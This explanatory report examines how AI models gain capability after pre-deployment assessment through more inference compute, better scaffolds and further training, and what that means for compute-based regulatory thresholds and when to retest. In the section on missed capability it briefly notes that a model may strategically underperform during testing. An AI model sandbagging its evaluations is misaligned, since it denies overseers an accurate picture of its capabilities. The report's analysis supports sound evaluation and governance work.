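# Capability gains after pre-deployment assessment: inference compute, post-training updates and when to test again

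## What is assessed before release, and what can change afterwards

A pre-deployment assessment is the set of tests and risk analyses that a developer carries out on an AI model before releasing it. For the most capable models, it includes tests for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding someone through making a biological weapon. The developer uses the results to decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with what protections.

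People can make a model more capable after the decision to release it by letting it work longer on each task, building better software around it, or training it further. Lawmakers in the European Union and California use the amount of computation that went into training to identify the models and developers that need the closest scrutiny. That amount stays the same when someone runs a finished model for longer or gives it better tools.

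### From the training run to the public

The first stage in building a large language model, such as one that powers a commercial chatbot, is pre-training. The developer feeds the model a huge collection of text, and often images and audio, and adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until it predicts that material well. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the field. The result is a base model, which has not yet been adapted for a particular use. During pre-training, the developer also saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

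Post-training comes next. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, such as radiological images, to improve it in one domain. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and the training process rewards the good ones. Sometimes people judge which answers are good, but for mathematics and code a program can often check them, which makes it easy to reward correct work in very large quantities. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. A model therefore passes through many checkpoints, and the one that testers examined may differ from the one that customers eventually use.

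A model is one part of a product. GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests. Developers also build scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The industry uses the term "agent" for a model that can pursue a goal through such a loop.

At about this point the developer runs its pre-deployment assessment, then releases the model. It may keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or publish them for anyone to download. It may also use the model internally before any customer sees it. After release the developer collects feedback, fine-tunes the model again and connects it to new sources of information, without repeating pre-training. Other companies may also alter the model, and regulators call these companies downstream modifiers. In practice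 the stages overlap considerably, and different firms sometimes carry them out.

### Three routes to a higher score

The simplest way to get more from a released model is to use more inference compute, the computation used to run a trained model on a task. Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer, and a user or developer can allow a longer chain. They can also have the model attempt a problem many times and keep the best attempt, or run a search over possible solutions. Researchers call these methods inference scaling, and none of them changes the model's weights from those that were assessed.

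Unlike training compute, inference compute can also be adjusted for each task. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that someone could spend 1,000 times more on a hard mathematics problem than on an easy question, whereas the cost of a larger pre-training run applies to every task. A test at an ordinary budget may therefore represent typical use quite well but be of little help to a regulator concerned about the rare user who spends heavily on a few questions. Ord's example is someone seeking information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons, who has no need to run the model at scale. However, performance often reaches a plateau where more compute does not improve it, at least until engineers find a better way to use that compute.

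A new scaffold can also improve what a model can do without changing its weights. For example, a model that gets details wrong when writing a program can use a terminal to run the program, read the error message and try again, and a memory file lets it keep track of what it has already tried. The developer, a customer or a hobbyist with access to the model can supply this software. Adding a scaffold tends to increase inference compute too, since a loop that permits fifty attempts also uses the compute for fifty attempts, so experimenters need to take some care to separate the two effects.

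Further training produces new weights. It can range from a light fine-tune on a few examples to a long period of reinforcement learning. A developer can also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that repeated updates let capabilities accumulate.

Developers can also use extra inference compute for this kind of training. As Ord describes the process, a developer gives a model a large inference budget, collects the improved answers and trains the next version to produce answers of that quality without the extra compute. The developer can then repeat the cycle with the new version. Ord doubts that anyone can say how far this process will go for language models. It may plateau quickly or require years of engineering.

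### Missed capability and added capability

A model may do better in March than in its assessment the previous September for two reasons. The capability may already have been in the weights in September, but the testers failed to bring it out. Or later training may have created the capability or strengthened a weak one.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fine-tuning that elicits a latent capability from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. In testing, elicitation means trying to bring out a model's full capability through prompts, tools, compute or fine-tuning. The two cases can look identical before fine-tuning. Two models may both fail every exercise when a tester simply asks, one because it lacks the skill and the other because the request didn't bring the skill out. After a few rounds of fine-tuning, both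 may pass.

The measure that Donoway and colleagues propose rests on how much information the training has to write into the model. Show the model a set of labelled examples, one at a time. Before each update, record its loss, which is the number of bits needed to correct its prediction. Then compare each of those losses with the average loss of the finished model on fresh examples, and add up the differences:

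excess description length = Σ (loss on example *i* before training on it − final average test loss)

The sum estimates how much general structure the model learned from the data. Eliciting a latent capability may take very little data and compute, while teaching a new one takes more, in an amount that is easier to predict. The paper supports the measure with proofs and toy models, and the empirical work is in a companion paper.

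Unlocking a capability that a model already has takes fewer resources than adding a new one. This matters a great deal for safety, because an actor with few resources may be able to do it. The distinction also determines the remedy. If testers missed an existing capability, they needed a better test: a larger inference budget, a stronger scaffold, or some fine-tuning as part of the assessment. Repeating the old test every six months would keep missing it. If later training added the capability, even a flawless original test could not have found it, and only a new test on the new weights would.

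The three routes do not fit neatly into these two categories. Extra inference compute and new scaffolds leave the weights unchanged, so any capability they reveal was in principle available on release day. In practice, testers could not have used a scaffold that nobody had written yet, and they may not have had the budget of a determined user two years later. This is a reason to retest an unchanged model when elicitation methods improve. Further training can reveal existing capability, add new capability, or do both, and a higher score does not show which has happened.

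*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI for offensive hacking, treats a provider's capability evaluation as a lower bound on what the model can do. An outsider with a better scaffold, more compute or a different guess about the model's strengths may get better results, and the model may underperform strategically during testing. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a published score is little more than a claim about a testing configuration unless the testers state how they elicited it.

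A pre-deployment assessment shows what one checkpoint did or failed to do with a specified amount of inference compute and specified tools and safeguards. It gives no direct evidence of what a different checkpoint could do, or what the same checkpoint could do with more compute or a better scaffold, although a careful tester can leave a margin for these changes.

The margin needed depends partly on how much control the developer keeps. A company that serves a model from its own computers can monitor what customers get the model to do and tighten the limits. It can do neither after publishing the weights, which is why *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* calls for elicitation testing before an open release.

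Tests can also overstate what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models may have seen benchmark questions during training, and that results from controlled settings often overstate how useful a system will be in ordinary work. A higher score after release is therefore weak evidence of greater danger unless the test resembles the harmful task. The same model may be less useful for routine office work than its benchmark scores suggest, yet more capable than its assessment suggests when a patient expert uses it.

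### Why lawmakers count training compute

Thorough assessments are expensive, and a regulator cannot demand one for every model. Lawmakers needed an easily measured marker to select models for scrutiny, and they chose training compute, the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. One Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). Reaching 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, would take about 53,000 such chips running for a week at that speed, and more in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

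A developer can calculate training compute from the model's design and the quantity of data, or from the hardware and running time, and a cloud provider can confirm the usage without seeing the design. Training compute is also hard to manipulate. A developer might lower a benchmark score to below a legal threshold without changing the model much, but for a given architecture and training method, it cannot reduce the compute without making the model worse. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also spares small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute for a 10^25 FLOP run cost roughly $7 million in 2024, and for a 10^26 FLOP run roughly $70 million, on optimistic assumptions about rental prices.

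The developer also knows early how much compute training will use. *Recital 112*, an explanatory paragraph in the EU AI Act (ai-act-law.eu), says that training requires compute to be allocated in advance, so a provider can tell before the end of a run whether the model will cross the compute threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a more detailed timetable. Three to twelve months before training, a developer has only a rough idea of the total. In the last days or weeks before the start, when the chips are committed and the design is final, it has a confident estimate. The model's capabilities can't be tested at that stage because it hasn't been trained yet.

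Compute is a useful measure only if it is connected with what models can do, and for years the connection was strong. Researchers found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute spent on pre-training and a model's loss, and models with lower loss generally performed better across a range of tasks. Heim and Koessler caution that compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. They call compute a "very crude proxy" and recommend it only as an initial filter, after which evaluations of the model itself should determine what protections it needs. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* similarly describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for capability, and acknowledges that people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better once it is on the market.

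Much of the case for the marker assumed that pre-training used nearly all the compute and produced most of the capability. In 2024 Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pre-training, which was one of their reasons for not counting it. A year later Erben and colleagues cited an estimate that DeepSeek had used about 20% of R1's compute budget for post-training, and Ord cited reports that xAI had used roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training.

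A large post-training run adds to the training compute total. Erben and colleagues worry more about a developer repeatedly improving one base model with methods that need little compute, which would increase its capability while barely changing the total. They thought this would make compute thresholds ineffective, though they saw no sign of it in 2025. Inference compute used and scaffolds built after release add nothing to the total. Ord still sees a use for thresholds, arguing that the most capable models will probably continue to be those trained with a great deal of compute, which also benefit from longer inference.

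Judging whether that defence is good enough requires evidence on how much models' capabilities rise after an assessment, how fast they rise, and whether anyone applying the existing rules would notice.

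## Theory: how far other improvements can stand in for training compute

Suppose a longer chain of thought raises a model's score on a mathematics test by ten points, and web access raises its score on a general-knowledge test by fifteen. Fifteen points on an easy test may mean less than ten on a hard one, so the figures don't show which change did more. A regulator also can't compare either gain with a legal threshold counted in FLOP. Some researchers have therefore converted such gains into training compute, by estimating how much larger a training run would need to be to produce the same improvement.

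### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this quantity the compute-equivalent gain. They take a model trained with an amount of compute C and compare its performance with and without an enhancement. They then estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the enhanced score. The gain is the ratio of the two:

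compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Both amounts assume efficient training, meaning that no smaller run could have reached the same score.

One of their examples is Toolformer, a small language model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. Davidson and colleagues put its training compute at 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP. It outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 21 times as much, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. Because Toolformer did better than GPT-3, the true gain must be equivalent to more than a 21-fold increase in training compute, and the paper records it as "more than 20". The fine-tuning used about 10^19 FLOP, roughly 0.1% of the original training compute.

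The same tools helped less on other tasks. On question answering, Toolformer outperformed a model trained with about seven times as much compute, a gain of more than 7. Although one of its tools was a translator, it hardly improved at translation, so its gain there was 1.

Davidson and colleagues sorted enhancements into five kinds. The table gives an example of each, with its costs.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Inference compute per task |
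|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Toolformer | from 1 to more than 20 | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting | showing the model worked examples of step-by-step reasoning | about 9 on some tests | none | up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding | a program that has the model write code, test it and search for better versions | more than 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 times |
| Solution choice | a second model that rates 100 candidate answers and submits the best | more than 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 times |
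| Data | fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | about 5 on science tests, more than 67 on mathematics | about 10% | unchanged |

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* is a summary, under the same title, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that took part in the work. It estimates that some of the gains match those from using 5 to 20 times the training compute, for less than 1% of the training cost. The estimate is dated because it rests on models such as GPT-3 and on techniques published by 2023. Some developers now apply several of these techniques before release. Current reasoning models, for example, write out their steps without any special prompt. Users can't get the same gain again from a technique that the developer applied before the assessment. The figures are better evidence that cheap methods can bring large improvements than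 of how much improvement remains in a model released today.

### Why the gains are hard to add up

Davidson and colleagues took their results from the papers that introduced each technique and ran no experiments themselves. Those papers' authors had some incentive to choose tests on which the technique did well. Davidson and colleagues express little confidence in any single estimate, but they think the estimates are informative together.

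The ratio can also mislead even when the arithmetic is correct. If extra training barely improves a model's score on some test, C′ becomes enormous, and even a modest enhancement appears equivalent to a huge increase in training compute. For one difficult mathematics test, a simple fitted curve gave a gain of 1.2 million for fine-tuning combined with majority voting, in which the model answers many times and submits the most common answer. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these results implausible. The gain from step-by-step reasoning has a related problem because the large model in that comparison was undertrained for its size. When they repeated the estimate with a newer family of models, the gains were much smaller.

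This ratio can't be calculated for many scaffolds. A language model without any surrounding software can't browse the web or operate laboratory equipment, however much compute went into training it, so C′ doesn't exist. This is a serious gap when assessing dangerous capabilities, because a scaffold that makes a new kind of task possible may matter more than one that raises the score on an existing test by a few points.

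Davidson and colleagues suspect that combining techniques yields much less than the product of their separate gains, because such products soon become implausibly large. Step-by-step reasoning, worth 9 times the training compute, and a rating model, worth 26 times, would together be worth 234 times. The researchers found few studies that measured techniques both separately and together. AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, provides some evidence. Its developers added six enhancements one at a time to a model with a billion parameters, and the share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, although three of the six steps lowered the score slightly. With all six, a model trained with about one-sixth of the compute did slightly better than the original model without them.

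### Exchanging inference compute for training compute

In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) asked the narrower question of how much training compute a developer can save by using more compute for inference while keeping performance the same.

Using a model once takes very little compute compared with training it. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that training GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 FLOP and that producing one token, a word or part of a word, takes 3 × 10^11. An answer of 1,000 tokens would therefore take 3 × 10^14 FLOP, and 10,000 such answers would take 3 × 10^18, a hundred-thousandth of the training compute. A user with one important problem can therefore multiply the inference compute many times and still use far less than the developer used for training.

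How much training compute can be replaced by inference compute depends on the task. For most language tasks, except those that depend on specific factual knowledge, Villalobos and Atkinson expected 10 to 100 times more inference compute to replace about ten times the training compute. Where a problem requires a sequence of reasoning steps, or divides into easier parts, 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute might replace about 100 times the training compute. Where it is easy to check answers and make many attempts, 100,000 to a million times more inference compute might replace 1,000 to 10,000 times the training compute, though they had seen this only in coding problems and formal mathematical proofs.

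Extra attempts are much more useful when the answers can be checked. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If a program can test every answer, the user will find any correct one. Otherwise the user has to guess among 100 answers, most of them wrong. In the AlphaCode data, when the system could submit only ten answers per problem, extra attempts substituted for about a tenfold increase in training compute but used 28 times the inference compute. Attempts beyond that did not help.

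When the system could check every attempt, the fitted curve suggested that training compute could be cut by a factor of 1,000 or more. Villalobos and Atkinson had low confidence in this figure because they had extrapolated well beyond the data and because extra attempts eventually stopped helping on an easier set of mathematics problems. But they named hacking as a task where attempts might be easy to check. An attacker usually knows whether an attempt to break into a system has worked. Thousands of failures on a practice copy of the target have little consequence, but on a live network they may alert the defenders.

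Each technique works only over a limited range, beyond which extra inference compute adds little or nothing. According to Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns*, this range is often a few orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Combining techniques can extend it. In the board game Hex, the savings from two techniques added up almost completely, but Villalobos and Atkinson regarded this as a special case. Where answers can't be checked easily, they estimated that combinations could save at most around two to three orders of magnitude of training compute, and thought the savings might be smaller for tasks without a sequence of steps.

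Newer theory helps to explain why there is no single exchange rate between inference and training compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) represents answering a question as a partly random search through a network of skills that the model acquired in training. A simplified version gives formulas for the chance of success and the compute required for several methods, including chain of thought, branching searches and repeated attempts. The formulas reproduce a pattern seen in experiments, in which accuracy rises by the same number of points each time inference compute is multiplied by ten. Going from 10 to 100 units therefore adds as many points as going from 100 to 1,000, with a tenth of the extra compute.

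If training compute follows a similar line, the exchange rate depends on the two slopes. Let ten times more training compute add *a* points to a score, and ten times more inference compute add *b* points. Ten times the inference compute is then worth this much training compute:

training-compute factor = 10^(b/a)

The factor is about 3 when inference adds half as many points as training, and 10 when it adds as many. Both slopes vary with the task and the model, and in the theory of Ellis-Mohr and colleagues, the best way to use inference compute does too. A straight line can't continue forever, because no score can exceed 100%.

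### A worked example

According to Ord's summary of the earlier research, ten times more inference compute can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training compute, but the gains often plateau after a few orders of magnitude. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an earlier version of his essay, gives the same range as half to one order of magnitude.

If a model was trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the amount at which EU law presumes systemic risk, its user could multiply the inference compute by 10,000 in four tenfold steps. At the low rate, each step is equivalent to tripling the training compute, so four steps are equivalent to multiplying it by 81. At the high rate, they are equivalent to multiplying it by 10,000. The table shows how much training compute an ordinary model would need to match this one after each step.

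| Inference compute multiplied by | Equivalent training compute at 3 times per step | Equivalent training compute at 10 times per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| 100 | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| 10,000 | 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP |

Ord illustrates such a case with a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that performs like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. Over four steps, this implies a rate of about 5.6 per step, which is inside his range. At either rate, the model performs like one above the EU threshold after four steps, though its actual training compute is still 10^24 FLOP.

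If performance plateaus after two steps, the model never gets past the second row, and using 10,000 times the inference compute is no better than using 100 times. At the low rate, the model falls just short of matching a 10^25 FLOP model, while at the high rate it matches one trained with 10^26 FLOP, the figure in California's law. The plateau also reduces the uncertainty, because the high estimate is 11 times the low one after two steps but more than 120 times after four.

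The plateau can move as techniques improve. Ord cites OpenAI's o3, which could use 10,000 times as much inference compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. But these are two different models, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone could usefully increase one finished model's inference compute 10,000 times. Ord considers increases of perhaps 100,000 times for someone with only a few important tasks, but the equivalence would hold only for those tasks. Longer reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, for instance, although a search tool might.

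### Whether a model can skip generations

Heim and Koessler accept that enhancements can be worth 5 to 20 times the training compute, but they doubt these will let a model "leapfrog" several generations of scaling. They expect pre-training to remain critical to what a model can do, and enhancements to improve gradually. Some enhancements also work better on larger models, so a new technique may make every model more capable while leaving the ones with the most training compute ahead. Heim and Koessler cite Davidson and colleagues in support, but that paper leaves open how much total improvement is possible.

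The newest evidence mostly supports them on inference compute. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared public test results for many models, grouped by training compute and by the number of tokens they produced. He was then a fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international agreement built on compute thresholds. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. In every release period he examined, performance levelled off as the number of tokens rose, although on most tests newer models could use more tokens before this happened.

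On a test of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, and models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla reports the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 25), but the two token counts differ by a factor of about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Depending on which figure is used, ten times the tokens would replace roughly five to seven times the training compute, which is within Ord's range. Tokens are an imperfect measure of compute because a smaller model usually uses less compute per token.

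Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the plateaus slightly undermine Ord's example of a 10^24 FLOP model reaching the level of a 10^27 FLOP model. His data are inconclusive because they leave out repeated attempts with a check on each answer, the method for which Villalobos and Atkinson predicted the largest savings. The tests are also mainly in science, mathematics and programming, and for most closed models the training compute is itself an estimate. The results make it unlikely that longer reasoning alone could improve a model by the equivalent of several generations, but they provide little evidence about what a well-funded search could achieve with a reliable way to recognise success.

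Larger models gain more from additional reasoning only on some tasks. Ruiloba Portilla also compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, a test of tool-using agents. He suggests that larger models benefit most on harder tests, while smaller models can still make good progress on easier ones.

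Heim and Koessler's assumption that fine-tuning uses little compute compared with pre-training now holds less well, as the reports about R1 and Grok 4 suggest. Their argument also concerns relative capability more than absolute capability. If every model improves as much as it would from ten times the training compute, the order stays the same, but a model that was too weak to help with a cyberattack last year may now be strong enough. A threshold meant to find the leading models would still work, but one meant to catch every model above a fixed level of danger would miss some.

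### How large a safety buffer

To allow for future enhancements, Heim and Koessler suggest setting the threshold lower than current capabilities would justify, with a safety buffer of "an order of magnitude or so" in equivalent training compute. A regulator who expected dangerous capabilities to appear at 10^26 FLOP might therefore begin scrutiny at 10^25 FLOP.

In the worked example, a tenfold buffer just covers the ninefold gain of a model that plateaus after two steps at the low rate. It doesn't cover the hundredfold gain at the high rate, or the savings of 100 to 1,000 times that Villalobos and Atkinson thought combinations of techniques might bring. A buffer of 1,000 times would cover all of these, but it would lower the threshold to 10^23 FLOP and bring in a great many models that pose little danger. In 2024, Heim and Koessler already described a threshold between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP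 as very cautious, with the highest risk of burdening developers of harmless models.

Davidson and colleagues propose building a different kind of buffer into the assessment itself. Testers would use the best enhancements available, and the developer would introduce protections before the model reached the level it considered dangerous. The paper cites Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a test task as passed if the model succeeded at least 10% of the time, and the danger threshold as met once the model had passed half of the tasks. Such a buffer can be tailored to the model and the danger, but unlike a lower compute threshold, it does not cover models that nobody has selected for assessment.

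Either buffer requires an estimate of how quickly enhancements will improve. Eli and Joel, working on risk assessment for SaferAI, tried to estimate this by extending the survey of Davidson and colleagues into a trend over time. They were particularly concerned with published or stolen models, since other people can keep adding enhancements to the same weights. They describe their estimates as very rough and partly guesswork, and conclude that the existing data are insufficient for a good forecast. For further work, they prioritise testing how well different enhancements combine, and measuring gains directly on tests related to dangerous capabilities rather than using an average across ordinary tasks.

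## Experiments with the same model, more compute and better software

Researchers can measure some of these gains directly by running the same finished model with a small and a large token budget, or inside two different scaffolds. The weights don't change, so any reliable difference in results comes from the compute or the software.

### How a finished model uses extra compute

A model can use extra compute serially, by writing a longer chain of thought in a single attempt, where it can go back and correct mistakes. It can also use extra compute in parallel, by attempting the same problem several times. An exact checker (such as a test suite for a computer program), a vote, or a second model trained to score the answers then selects one.

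Search combines the two. The system generates several possible next steps, scores each partial solution and continues from the most promising ones. If it scores individual steps rather than only final answers, it can abandon a bad line before using the compute to finish it.

In an agent loop, the result of each command adds to the text the model must read at the next step, and the model can read only a limited amount at once. When a long task reaches that limit, the scaffold can delete the oldest text or have the model replace its history with a summary (compaction). Without some such method, a budget of millions of tokens is of little use.

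### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The earlier example of 100 attempts with a 1% chance each is one case of a general formula, for independent attempts that each succeed with chance *p*. The chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 2%, ten attempts give an 18% chance of success, 50 give 64%, and 250 give more than 99%.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had models attempt mathematics and programming problems up to 10,000 times each and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults with tests to check each repair, a DeepSeek model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, the maximum allowed per fault. The best system at the time solved 43% in a single attempt.

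That is a large gain, but much smaller than the formula seems to imply. If the model had a 15.9% chance of repairing every fault on each attempt, it should have solved 97% of them within 20 attempts. The gain was smaller because the model could repair some faults on most attempts and others hardly ever, so a run of failures on one fault is evidence that the next attempt will fail too. At the extreme, a family of small models called Pythia solved none of the contest programming problems in 10,000 attempts at each.

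Brown and colleagues found that a different curve often fitted coverage *c* better:

c ≈ exp(a·k^b)

Here *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to each model and task. A curve through the two SWE-bench Lite results predicts about 27% coverage after five attempts, and the researchers measured 29.6%. They caution that such curves fit less exactly than the scaling laws for training do, and on some tasks the fit was visibly poor.

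Attempts are even less independent when a model makes them one after another in the same run. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, let models submit up to 999 answers per run. A second model stopped the run once it judged three or more consecutive answers equivalent. On four of the five main tests, when models got no feedback on their answers, 92% to 100% of runs ended this way, with plenty of tokens left.

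The results are much worse without a reliable checker. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues increased the number of attempts by a small Llama model from 100 to 10,000, and coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But the methods they used to pick one answer, voting and a scoring model, raised the final score from 40.5% to 41.4% at most. Automatic checkers also make mistakes. For 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the tests gave inconsistent results on the same repair.

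### Early experiments with reasoning and search

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) included a chart of o1's accuracy on AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam for school students, against inference compute. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, the pattern that the formulas of Ellis-Mohr and colleagues reproduce. The extra reasoning took time. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs puzzle benchmarks, found that an early version of o1 needed 70 hours for 400 of the foundation's puzzles, compared with 30 minutes for OpenAI's older GPT-4o.

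OpenAI also tested o1 with repeated attempts. It solved 74% of the AIME problems with one attempt each and 83% when the answer was chosen by a vote among 64 attempts. It solved 93% when a trained scoring model chose among 1,000 attempts, though this changed both the number of attempts and the method of choosing. OpenAI also tested a version trained further for programming on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, using the contest's graders to check its submissions. This version scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem, the same number human contestants had, and 362 with 10,000, which was above the gold medal threshold.

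Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, studied how best to use a fixed amount of inference compute. They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 competition mathematics problems, sorted into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them. On easier problems, where the first answer was usually close, it was often better to have the model revise its answer repeatedly. Harder problems needed independent attempts or a step-by-step search, because the first approach might be wrong altogether. By choosing the method for each level, the researchers used about a quarter of the compute to match the accuracy of simply scoring many separate attempts. That figure excludes the compute used to judge difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts per problem.

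They then compared the small model with one about 14 times its size, which takes about 14 times as much compute to train and run. They let the small model use the difference as extra inference compute. It often did better than the large model on easy and intermediate problems. On the hardest problems, extra inference compute helped very little, and a larger model was the better use of compute.

The balance also depended on how much the model would be used. A developer expecting heavy use has less compute to spare for each question, which favours the larger model on hard questions. A person with one important question can spend more compute on it, which weakens that advantage. The results don't reflect inference compute alone, because Snell and colleagues also had to fine-tune PaLM 2 to revise its answers and judge individual steps. Even the strongest models of the time did both badly, but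 the researchers expected later models to have these skills.

Later work extended the pattern with openly available models. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reported that a one-billion-parameter model with a well-chosen search method outscored a 405-billion-parameter model on a mathematics test. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared methods across eight models and four sets of reasoning problems and found that no single method was always best. A tester who tries only one may therefore miss much of the gain. These experiments mostly use mathematics problems, where answers are short and the model usually has the necessary knowledge. Snell and colleagues chose their problems for that reason.

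### Cyber tasks at larger budgets

The closest evidence on a dangerous capability comes from AISI. Its narrow cyber tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must recover hidden text from a practice system. Finding the text proves success, so these tasks are easy to check.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports separate exercises by AISI and the security company Irregular, both with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, with compaction, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns of the agent loop. Older models improved somewhat, but those released in or after November 2025 improved more and could make productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

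AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. To illustrate what this could mean for an assessment, it describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% of the time at 50 million. That increase in budget is a little over four and a half doublings, so each would add about five points. A tester who stopped at 2 million tokens would report that the model nearly always fails.

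McFadyen and colleagues checked whether the curves had flattened by the end of the test. They counted a curve as flat if ten times more tokens would add less than one percentage point at the rate seen near the limit. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, none of the ten models' curves had flattened at 50 million tokens. In results from The Last Ones, a practice network where an agent must complete 32 steps, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off, apparently because the later steps were too hard for it. The newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had levelled off near the top of the scale, although AISI had found an earlier checkpoint of that model still improving at the same limit.

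AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, reports results in human working time. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes 80% of the time. For the best models on AISI's narrow cyber tasks, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Testing only with the smaller budget would therefore have substantially understated what these models could do.

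Small token budgets distort measurements of long tasks the most. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed to complete each task with the time it takes a person. It used 78 of its own tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. Agents needed thousands of tokens for tasks that take a person a minute and millions for hour-long tasks. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Token use varied widely around the trend, so human time is only a rough guide to the budget a test needs.

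The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the preceding year, AISI's estimated trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The news site The Decoder gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. A regulator who used the slower trend to decide how often to test would test too rarely.

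AISI had too few runs to measure success rates precisely, and it couldn't separate the contribution of its scaffold from that of the models. The tasks are also becoming too easy to show what a model could do with a large token budget. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed nearly all of the longest tasks in the narrow suite with only 2.5 million tokens.

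### Where more tokens stop helping

McFadyen and colleagues ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five tests outside cybersecurity. They compared results at budgets typical of published evaluations with results at much larger ones.

| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
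| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (questions about medical care) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two software tests rose little, partly because the typical token budgets for these tests were already large. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on them when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and results varied widely between models.

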